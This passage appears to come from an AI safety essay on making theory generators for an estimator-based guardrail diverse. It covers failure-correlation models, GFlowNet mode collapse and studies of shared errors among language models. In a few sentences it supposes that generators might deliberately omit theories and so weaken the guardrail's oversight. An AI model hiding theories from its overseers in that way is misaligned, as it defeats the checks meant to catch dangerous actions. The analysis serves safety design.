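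Eckhardt and Lee's programs decide by majority vote, a rule that would tend to exclude hard theories. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, apply the formula to a nuclear plant's protection system, which is closer to a union because either of two programs can order a shutdown. They warn that the model describes averages over many possible systems, and that measuring the difficulty of even one input would take many independently developed programs. The formula therefore shows why a developer shouldn't multiply miss rates together, but it can't give the correct figure for a particular pool.

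### Using different methods on purpose

Difficulty depends on the training method as well as on the theory. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If one generator comes from method A and another from method B, then

P(both miss) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

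The covariance is positive if the same theories tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if theories that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent generators would.

Suppose each of three training methods produces generators that miss a tenth of theories with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05. Each generator misses 14 percent of theories on average, but the pool's performance depends on whether the hard tenth is the same for all three methods.

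| Overlap between the methods' hard theories | Two generators both miss | Three generators all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Half of each method's hard theories are hard for every method | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| None | 1.2% | 0.08% |

When the generators' misses don't overlap, the pool's miss rates are lower than the 2.0 and 0.27 percent expected if misses were independent. But partial overlap removes most of this advantage, because the theories that are hard for every method account for nearly all the remaining misses. A developer gains more by finding one method that handles those theories than by adding several that differ only on other theories.

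Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, a system that needs only one of its programs to work should spread its programs as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five programs and three methods (A, B and C), AABBC is better than AAABC. If the methods in the example have no overlap, AAABC misses theories about nine times as often as AABBC.

Under a fixed budget, using different methods can't make up for poor generators. Littlewood and colleagues point out that even if method B fails in very different places from method A, it can fail so often that a pair of programs from A and B is worse than two programs from A. They also doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Negative covariance is a reasonable aim when designing a pool of generators, but a safety calculation shouldn't rely on it without measurements.

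### The floor set by common causes

Some misses have a cause that affects every generator at once. If a utility never recorded the age of its pipes, no generator working from its records can propose a theory about one particular old pipe. Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the *beta-factor model*. It splits a component's failure probability q into a part (1 − β)q that is independent of the other components and a part βq that strikes all of them together. For n generators, the chance that all miss is approximately

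P(all miss) ≈ [(1 − β)q]ⁿ + βq

The first term shrinks quickly as n grows, while the second doesn't change. If q is 14 percent and β is 0.1, the result is 3.0 percent for two generators, 1.6 percent for three and 1.4 percent for five. Adding more generators can't bring it below 1.4 percent. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of failures in engineered systems, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

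The right β for theory generators is unknown. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, which would put the floor in this example between 1.0 and 5.6 percent. Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. If better training halves each generator's miss rate to 7 percent but leaves the common causes untouched, the floor remains at 1.4 percent and β doubles to 0.2. An estimate that kept β at 0.1 would put the floor at 0.7 percent, making the pool look safer than it is.

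The model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause disables either one component or all of them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore uses a more detailed model in its handbook that also counts shared failures of some components, but it still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce. In terms of difficulty, the floor is the share of theories with θ equal to 1, which no generator of the available kinds will ever propose. With only three or four generators, it is hard to tell these theories from ones with a difficulty of 0.95. Adding generators will eventually turn up the theories at 0.95, but finding those at 1 requires changing what the generators have in common.

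### What developers can vary

The easiest thing to change is the random start, meaning a generator's initial weights and the order in which it receives its training data. A second start can recover theories that the first run missed by accident. Similarly, Tandem computers ran two copies of the same program slightly out of step. Littlewood and colleagues report that this protected against 82 percent of failures caused by software, because many bugs depended on the exact state of the machine. But a new start requires a full training run and draws another generator from the same population, so it doesn't change any theory's difficulty.

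Training generators on different data can remove misses that come from missing knowledge. If one generator learned mostly from manuals for plastic pipes, another could learn from repair records for cast-iron mains. Dividing a fixed body of data among the generators makes each of them weaker, so a common core plus some sources unique to each generator is probably better. How the data is processed also matters. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a step called contextualization turns every raw source into statements and labels each one as either somebody's claim or a direct observation. They specify what this step must achieve but have not yet given an algorithm for it. If all the generators share one implementation, an error that drops or mislabels maintenance reports will affect them all.

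Developers should also vary the tests they use to find and repair gaps. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that testing can make each program more reliable while making the programs more alike. Suppose a developer tests each of two generators from the earlier example on half of all theories and perfectly repairs every miss found. Each generator's miss rate falls from 14 to 7 percent. If both are tested on the same half, 4.6 percent of theories are still missed by both. That figure falls to 2.3 percent if the halves are chosen independently, and to zero if they don't overlap. Real repairs are less reliable, but testing every generator on one popular benchmark still wastes some of the benefit of testing.

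Changing the architecture can help when a generator misses a theory because of how it searches. A language model writes a theory from beginning to end and tends to continue familiar phrases. A program that searches over cause-and-effect diagrams could add a link between frost and pipe damage that a language model would rarely write down. But less common architectures often have weaker tools, and developers have less experience with them, so the unusual generator may miss many theories that the standard one finds.

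A generator learns to produce the kinds of theories that its training objective rewards. If developers reward all their generators for human approval, they may all avoid explanations that people find disappointing. Developers could instead reward one generator for null hypotheses, which none of the 26 language models in the test described earlier proposed unprompted. They could reward another for theories that imply danger, as long as the reward depends only on the content of the theory. Rewarding it for each blocked action would make the reward depend on the consequences of an answer, and LawZero's training rules exclude such rewards for the estimator. Unusual objectives also produce more bad theories, which take up the estimator's time.

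The language in which a generator writes theories also affects how often it proposes each one, because length determines the prior in the 2025 design. Theory C is short in a language with a word for "crack", but longer in one that describes only gauges, valves and customers, where the idea has to be built up from other terms. If this takes ten extra bits, C's prior falls by a factor of 1,024 and its posterior weight drops from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent. A generator that samples by posterior weight would then propose C about once in 9,200 draws instead of once in ten.

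A second generator with a richer language would add C to the pool, but if the estimator still measures length in the poorer language, C gets almost no weight and the estimated chance of a burst stays near 0.1 percent. The estimator could instead average the priors from both languages. C's prior would then be at least half of its value in the language that suits it better. That would give C about 5 percent of the weight and raise the estimate to 3.3 percent, so the guardrail would block the action at its 1 percent threshold. Each extra language needs a reliable translator, and developers have to choose how to weight the languages in the average.

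Using a different developer changes many things at once, including content filters, tools and unexamined assumptions. Jones recommends different technologies and manufacturers for the same reason, along with avoiding shared control, power and location. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Competing developers might also refuse to disclose how likely their generators are to propose each theory, which importance sampling requires. And generators from different companies may still miss the same theories if both companies bought the same data or trained on outputs from the same older model, which could also pass on shared aims.

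The combined effect of these choices is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues note that two programming languages and two test methods give four combinations, and that you can't tell how different the combinations are just from knowing how different the languages are and how different the test methods are. If I could change only a few things, I would vary data and language before random starts, because changing them can make it easy to generate a theory that is hard for every existing generator.

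### Training generators to differ

Instead of varying the ingredients and hoping for different results, developers can reward difference directly. *Negative correlation learning* does this for neural networks whose numerical predictions a system averages. It trains the networks together, and network i minimises

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the network's prediction, y is the correct value, f̄ is the average prediction of all the networks, and λ sets the strength of the reward for differing. Suppose the true pressure is 10. If two networks both predict 9, each has a squared error of 1, and so does their average. If one predicts 9 and the other 11, each still has a squared error of 1, but their average is exactly right.

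This works better for averaging the generators' outputs than for pooling their theories. Opposite numerical errors cancel in an average, but they don't improve a pool, because both generators can still overlook the cracked main. The bonus would instead have to reward each generator for proposing good theories that the others miss.

*DivDis*, short for "diversify and disambiguate", comes closer to this. It applies when several rules fit the labelled training data equally well. Suppose every recorded pressure drop happened on a night that was both cold and a weekend. One rule could attribute the drops to cold and another to weekend demand. DivDis trains a network with several output branches, or *heads*, in two stages:

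1. Every head must fit the labelled data. On a separate set of unlabelled cases, such as cold weekdays and warm weekends, training penalises the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.
2. A few extra labels then show which head to use.

A theory pool would keep the first stage and skip the second, because the estimator should weigh all the surviving rules. The method still needs unlabelled cases in which the rules disagree. It also produces predictions rather than explicit theories, so a further step would have to turn each head's rule into a theory. The heads usually share most of one network, so they all miss anything the shared part cannot represent.

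Training for difference also conflicts with keeping the generators independent. Generators that train together influence each other, and each can learn to leave a theory to another generator. Dividing the theories this way works well against honest misses, but it removes the backup against deliberate omission. If only one generator still proposes cracked pipes, the pool depends entirely on that generator for the theory, which is what a pool is supposed to prevent. A safer target is that at least two generators of different ancestry can easily propose each important class of theory.

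### How GFlowNets can miss a whole region

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score. Dung and Mai note that Scientist AI might use GFlowNet objectives to sample and weight theories. The score would then be a theory's prior times its likelihood.

One common training rule, *trajectory balance*, compares the two sides of an equation for each sequence of steps that ends in a theory T:

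loss = (log [Z × P_forward ÷ (score(T) × P_backward)])²

P_forward is the probability that the network takes those steps, and Z is its learned estimate of the total score of all theories. P_backward is the probability of undoing the steps in reverse order, which accounts for theories that the network can build in more than one order. If the loss is zero for every possible sequence, the network samples theories exactly in proportion to their scores. But training usually calculates the loss only for sequences that the network produces, so theories that it never builds add nothing to the measured loss.

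*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates this with a chain of 100 states. At each state the network either stops or moves on. Stopping at the first or last state scores 101, and stopping anywhere else scores 1. An untrained network that moves on half the time has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of reaching the last state. Training also teaches it to stop at the first state, where it has already found a high score. The network typically took about 190,000 attempts to discover the last state, and training had still not converged after 200,000.

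A theory can be at the far end of such a chain if its parts explain little on their own. Suppose the pressure drops result from a crack that opens only when frozen soil shifts a badly supported pipe. A generator that adds one cause at a time gets no reward for the first few, while the theory "the gauge reads low" scores well immediately. *Boosted GFlowNets (2025)* describes how this reinforces itself. The network collects most of its training data from the easy regions, and its rare visits to hard ones have little effect on its weights.

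Several GFlowNets with different random starts are likely to miss the same remote theories, because they all begin with short, nearly random searches and find the same easy explanations first. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the remote theories have a difficulty close to 1 for the whole population of generators.

Malek and colleagues address this with a second GFlowNet, whose score for an object is the original score plus a multiple of the main network's loss on it. The second network therefore tends to sample objects that the main one gets badly wrong, and the main network trains on examples from both. On one hard sequence-generation task, this method found over 40 times as many distinct valid solutions as the methods they compared it with. They prefer the loss to a simple bonus for novelty because a network may already handle an unvisited region correctly by generalising from similar ones.

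Two related methods also direct the search away from regions already explored. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains generators one after another, each shifting probability towards regions that the earlier ones cover poorly. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) trains a second sampler to seek high-scoring regions that the main one rarely visits. According to the paper, adding uniformly random search may not be enough when good candidates are sparse, even though it can in theory reach every candidate.

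These experiments used grids, sequences, molecules and similar objects with a known score, so they don't show how well the methods would find scientific theories. None of the methods can detect a good region that neither the main sampler nor its helper ever reaches. The experiments do suggest that developers could easily improve a pool by keeping the helper, which they might otherwise discard after training, as a separate source of candidates.

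### Choosing the next generator

The generator that performs best on its own may not be the best one to add to a pool that already has a few members. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study this choice for language models that judge statements true or false. The best group consists of the most accurate models if their errors are independent, but a slightly weaker model can add more information if errors are correlated. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

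In a test of 12 models on medical questions, the five this method chose had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate. The gain is small, and the best single model was already right about 83 percent of the time. Most of the selected models came from different developers. Another rule, which penalised overlap between the models' answers without accounting for shared errors, did worse, and its second and third picks were each only about 66 percent accurate.

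Turkmen and colleagues also prove that adding models can stop helping. If every model has accuracy a and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, the error rate of even the best possible combination approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average in the medical test, the limit is about 13 percent. This is the share of questions on which a typical model is more likely to be wrong than right, so more answers only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Eckhardt and Lee had found the same kind of limit for voting programs.

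A union of theory generators has no such limit under the same assumptions, because only one generator has to propose the theory. The share of theories missed can still fall very slowly as generators are added. If each generator misses half of all theories and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that all n miss a theory is exactly 1 ÷ (n + 1). Ten generators would all miss the same 9 percent of theories, compared with 0.1 percent if they were independent, and it would take 99 generators to reach 1 percent. Any theories that no generator can propose would also set a minimum that adding generators couldn't reduce.

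The selection rule for a union can be simpler than the one for true-or-false answers. Developers could assemble a test set of theories that turned out to matter in past cases and, at each step, add the generator that finds the most theories the pool still lacks. Suppose the first generator finds 80 out of 100. A second candidate finds 78, of which only 2 are new, while a third finds 40, of which 12 are new. The third is the better addition, although it finds far fewer theories overall. By a standard result on covering problems, a pool chosen this way covers at least 63 percent as many test-set theories as the best possible pool of the same size.

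But counting only new theories gives no credit for backing up an existing generator. If developers worry that a generator might omit theories deliberately, they could award one point for each new theory and half a point for each theory that only one existing member finds. The second candidate then scores 2 + 38 = 40 points and the third scores 12 + 14 = 26, which reverses the choice. The half points make sense only if the candidate has a different ancestry from the generator it backs up, since two closely related generators might omit the same theory for the same reason.

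## How often current models share the same errors

Finding out how much real models overlap takes experiments, because the formulas for coincident failure don't specify it. The oldest experiments use computer programs, because a tester can record exactly which inputs each program gets wrong. Newer ones compare language models on exam questions, forecasts and creative tasks. Nearly all of these experiments count shared errors, which are easier to observe than shared omissions. Two generators that favour the same wrong theory share an error, but the theory pool still contains the right theory if they also list it.

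### Programs written to the same specification

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without contacting each other. The program decided whether radar readings justified launching a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused the majority of these shared failures.

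Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Of these 48 versions, 27 never failed on the million inputs, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Like Knight and Leveson, they counted the inputs on which two or more versions failed. They found 429, whereas independent versions with the same individual failure rates would have produced about 115.

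One mistake caused most of the overlap. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees, a smaller circle also contains them, so these versions wrongly reported that the points didn't fit. The published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 faulty versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

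Changing the language or the agent system reduced identical failures only a little. Among the faulty versions, 63 percent of pairs in the same language had identical failures, compared with 55 percent of pairs in different languages. For agent systems, the figures were 65 percent for pairs from the same system and 55 percent for pairs from different ones. Choosing a particular agent mattered more, since none of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed.

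Redundancy still helped. Majority voting among three versions cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 percent of possible trios never failed. A union needs only one correct version, so it would do better if a reliable judge could recognise the correct output. In 92 percent of the trios, at least one version never failed.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of variety make failures more independent. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, encouraged step-by-step reasoning, or requested an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this count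 with the number expected by chance.

Suppose two programs take the same 30 tests, and one fails six while the other fails five. If their failures are unrelated, they should share 6 × 5 ÷ 30 = 1 failure on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.83. If they share three, their score is (3 − 1) ÷ 0.83, or about 2.4 standard deviations above chance. The average score in the experiment was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, about 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict.

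The next table shows how much voting among three programs improved reliability, as a percentage of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

| What the three programs share or vary | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but voting still achieved less than half the possible gain. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The pair of models with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59 percent of the possible gain with three programs. The most reliable pair reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 its stronger model reached alone. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed, which suggests that rewording the prompt may do little to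 diversify a pool of theories.

The method treats every test within a category as equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects difficult tests. However, the researchers read about 650 partly correct programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same flawed shortcut, which considered a grid's dimensions and ignored its layout. Two generators could similarly propose theories that look different but rest on the same false assumption, so counting distinct proposals may exaggerate how widely the generators have searched.

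### Agreement on the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60 percent on a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. It was 42 percent on a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, where random choice would give 13 percent.

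Having the same developer was associated with 2 percentage points more agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 points more on the second, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. On the first leaderboard, the regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

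Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Choosing one generator from each company might therefore produce two that are nearly identical.

Raw agreement is hard to compare across models because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA, to correct for this:

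CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws an answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct option the same average probabilities as the real models and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree as much as independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

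Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how much models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, rose with accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Preliminary results suggested that switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba may not be enough to make models differ.

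These baselines don't account for some questions being harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used, with a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation between language models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

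That result doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers estimated question difficulty from the same models' answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, mistakes common to those models counted as signs of hard questions, and the method found almost no correlation. As they added models from other companies, the method attributed more of these mistakes to similarity among OpenAI's models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related correction for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, the baseline is how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

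If every generator misses the cracked main, that theory is absent from the pool, whether it was inherently hard to find or the generators had all learned to overlook it. The explanation matters when a developer looks for a remedy, because a theory that is hard for today's language models to find could be easy for a person or a different kind of program.

### Correlated forecasts

Forecasting resembles the estimator's job more than the generator's, since the task is to assign probabilities to given statements. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.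 Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one source with some noise added.

The correlation is weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of each other and of the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is informative only if the human figures use the same definition of error. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared bias.

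*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. Errors from repeated runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is approximately

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies of a model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. This formula describes the benefit of averaging and can't be used to estimate a union's coverage.

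### Whether newer models are more alike

If errors become more similar as accuracy improves, a pool of the best current models could be less diverse than one assembled a few years ago. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* tests this with models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, the leading commercial models were more accurate than models with downloadable weights, but shared more of their errors with each other. The average error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a downloadable one.

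The pattern was less consistent on a second test, about the safety of answers. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still shared more errors than the downloadable models did, but the Gemini models' errors were only slightly more correlated, at 0.32 compared with 0.29. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests that a second estimator from a rival company might repeat many of the first one's mistakes, while a less accurate model could catch some of them.

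*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found a group of models that deviated in similar ways. Across 62 tasks, the average correlation between their deviation scores was 0.90. On the five tasks that best separated the models, this group had deviation scores above 80 percent, while the better-performing models scored below 30 percent. Adding one of the better-performing models would presumably contribute more than adding another member of the group.

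Nogueira and colleagues found a different trend in their programming experiment. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. For example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow on one problem, and the strongest models never made this mistake. But the researchers didn't test the largest frontier models. Both results could be true if models first stop making the basic mistakes that weak models share, and later come to share a smaller set of mistakes that are harder to avoid.

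Ability may now predict how similar two models are better than their developer does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same answer on a test of Colombian law. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic. This is another reason to test a weaker but unusual theory generator before rejecting it in favour of a strong one from a company new to the pool.

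### Questions that every model gets wrong

The union of several generators' outputs misses a theory only when every generator misses it, and the correlation between pairs can't determine how often that happens. Suppose three generators each miss half of all theories, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent generators would. If all three find the same quarter of the theories, and a different generator is the only one to find each of the other three quarters, the union misses nothing. If instead all three miss the same quarter, and a different generator is the only one to miss each of the other three quarters, the union misses 25 percent, even though the pairwise correlations are the same.

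Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured the share of questions that every model got wrong. The table compares that share with the error rate of the best single model and also includes the Colombian results from Manrique and colleagues.

| Test, with 15 models | Best single model wrong | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of standard exam and maths questions | 7.7% | 3.3% |
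| MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 9.5% | 1.6% |

On each test, when the best model missed a question, at least one other model got it right more than half the time. But the models still shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. If the 15 models in the Colombian test had made independent errors at their actual rates, they would all have missed a given question about three times in ten billion.

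Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1 percent). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between pairs predicted 2.1 percent, and a more detailed version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3 percent. A developer who measured only pairwise correlations would therefore have underestimated how often all the models fail together by more than half.

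The Colombian test shows how much the method of combining answers matters. The majority answer of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the 305 questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Voting did badly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so that option often got more votes than the correct answer.

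A union would have kept the correct answer on 300 of the 305 questions, including at least 43 that the vote got wrong. On those questions, an estimator would have to recognise the correct answer among more popular alternatives, so the pool would score 98.4 percent only with a perfect estimator. If the real estimator had learned the same misconceptions as the generators, it might give the correct answer too little weight even though the pool contained it.

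*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also found that choosing the right model was difficult. Four programs tried to predict from the question alone which model would answer correctly, and they captured almost none of the available gain. An estimator can examine the theories and calculate how well each one fits the data, so its task may be easier when good data exist.

Multiple choice also makes a union look better than it would be for theories, because a theory generator has no list of options guaranteed to include the truth. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), slightly more than the 98.4 percent in the Colombian test. The models clearly knew some law, since all of them were right on 31 percent of the questions, but guessing alone could have produced the same coverage.

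Models lose this advantage when they have to write their own answers. When Chen turned graduate-level multiple-choice science questions into free-response ones, every model got the same 12.7 percent wrong. The figure was 7.9 percent for programming problems, which were graded by running the code. On the written questions about Colombian law, no model's average correctness score exceeded 0.451 out of 1, although the best one had chosen the correct option 90.5 percent of the time in the multiple-choice format.

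The models all missed five of the Colombian questions, for several reasons. One question depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, much as a theory about a pipe's age may depend on records that no generator has. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and Manrique and colleagues found that models tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead. Similarly, models in the earlier test of 26 tended not to propose null hypotheses. Of the other two questions, one was ambiguous and the other concerned a contested legal doctrine, so a few of these shared errors may reflect problems with the test.

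### Similarity in open-ended answers

Creative tasks are closer to proposing theories because the model has to produce its own possibilities. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. For each request, the 50 answers that most resembled each other came from about eight different models on average.

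Those scores should be compared with scores for other answers on the same topic, not with the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of random pairs of answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original answers and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that met the same request with different ideas. A score in this range can therefore mean only that two answers address the same request. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

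The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers in a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers by what they compared time to. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river, but they made 37 different comparisons. In answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' study, 90.2 percent mentioned a river, and many other comparisons appeared rarely.

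A union of the answers, with duplicates removed, would keep the river and all the rarer comparisons, while a vote would keep only the river. In the sample of 750 answers, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors, and five of the 15 models gave most of these replies. Asking every generator for a list should therefore give a better idea of what it can propose than asking for its single best theory.

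Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for originality, with prompts that requested startling imagery or told the model to avoid what most language models would write. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The new prompts seem to have spread the answers more evenly over similar ideas. Neither study has a reliable human comparison, so it is unknown whether people would do better. People might also favor the river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

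Rewarding similar models for being different may not make them diverge. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had language models make choices with no right answer. Two models agreed 37 percent of the time on average when they had no reason to match. Pairs that agreed more often in this condition also tended to agree more often when rewarded for making different choices. A developer who tells two similar generators to propose different theories may therefore still get a lot of overlap.

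### What shared wrong answers reveal about missing theories

Two generators give the same wrong answer when both rank the same false theory first. They share an omission when neither proposes the true theory. Either can happen without the other, as the pumping station example shows.

Suppose the main is cracked, and two generators each assign a probability of 60 percent to theory A (the faulty gauge), 30 percent to theory B, and 10 percent to theory C (the crack). If a researcher asks each for its single best explanation, both give A every time, so they agree on a wrong answer. But if each generator instead draws ten theories at random from its own probabilities, there is about an 88 percent chance that their combined list includes C, even though the two generators are identical.

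Now suppose one generator proposes only A and the other proposes only B. Their wrong answers never match, so they would count as completely different in a study of agreement, even though both always omit C.

We therefore can't convert Kim and colleagues' results into a rate of shared omissions. Their 60 percent figure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong or whether the right answer was a close second. If the two generators above gave C a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, both would still answer A, but the chance of C appearing in their 20 combined draws would fall from 88 percent to 2 percent.

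Agreement on wrong answers is a poor basis for estimating how many omissions generators share, but it is better evidence about the causes. Similar training text, similar human feedback and copying from the same older model could all draw generators towards the same false theory. If they give that theory more probability, they must give others less, which makes some true theories less likely to appear. Strong agreement is therefore a good reason to test for shared omissions.

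The share of written answers that every model gets wrong is a closer measure, but it has two opposite biases. The rate is too high because each model usually gives one final answer, so a theory counts as missing even if several models would have listed it second. The rate could also be too low because experts already know the answers to test questions, and those answers may appear in the training data. A predictor for new scientific or safety problems may need theories that nobody has written down, and generators could miss those much more often. The 5 to 13 percent in Chen's written and programming tests shows that large pools still fail together, but it isn't an estimate of how often a theory pool would lack the true theory.

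A better test would use past cases where researchers know the explanation but the models could not have seen it. Researchers would ask each generator for a long list of theories and record whether the explanation appeared on it. They would then count the explanations missing from every list. Repeating the count with longer lists would separate explanations that the generators rank low from those they never produce.

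The clearest example of a shared omission is still the test in which none of 26 language models proposed a null hypothesis unprompted. In the coding agents' circle mistake, many versions similarly failed to consider that a smaller circle might contain the same points. In both experiments, variety among the models did not prevent an omission that a person with the right question in mind could have corrected in one sentence.

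## What randomised sampling adds

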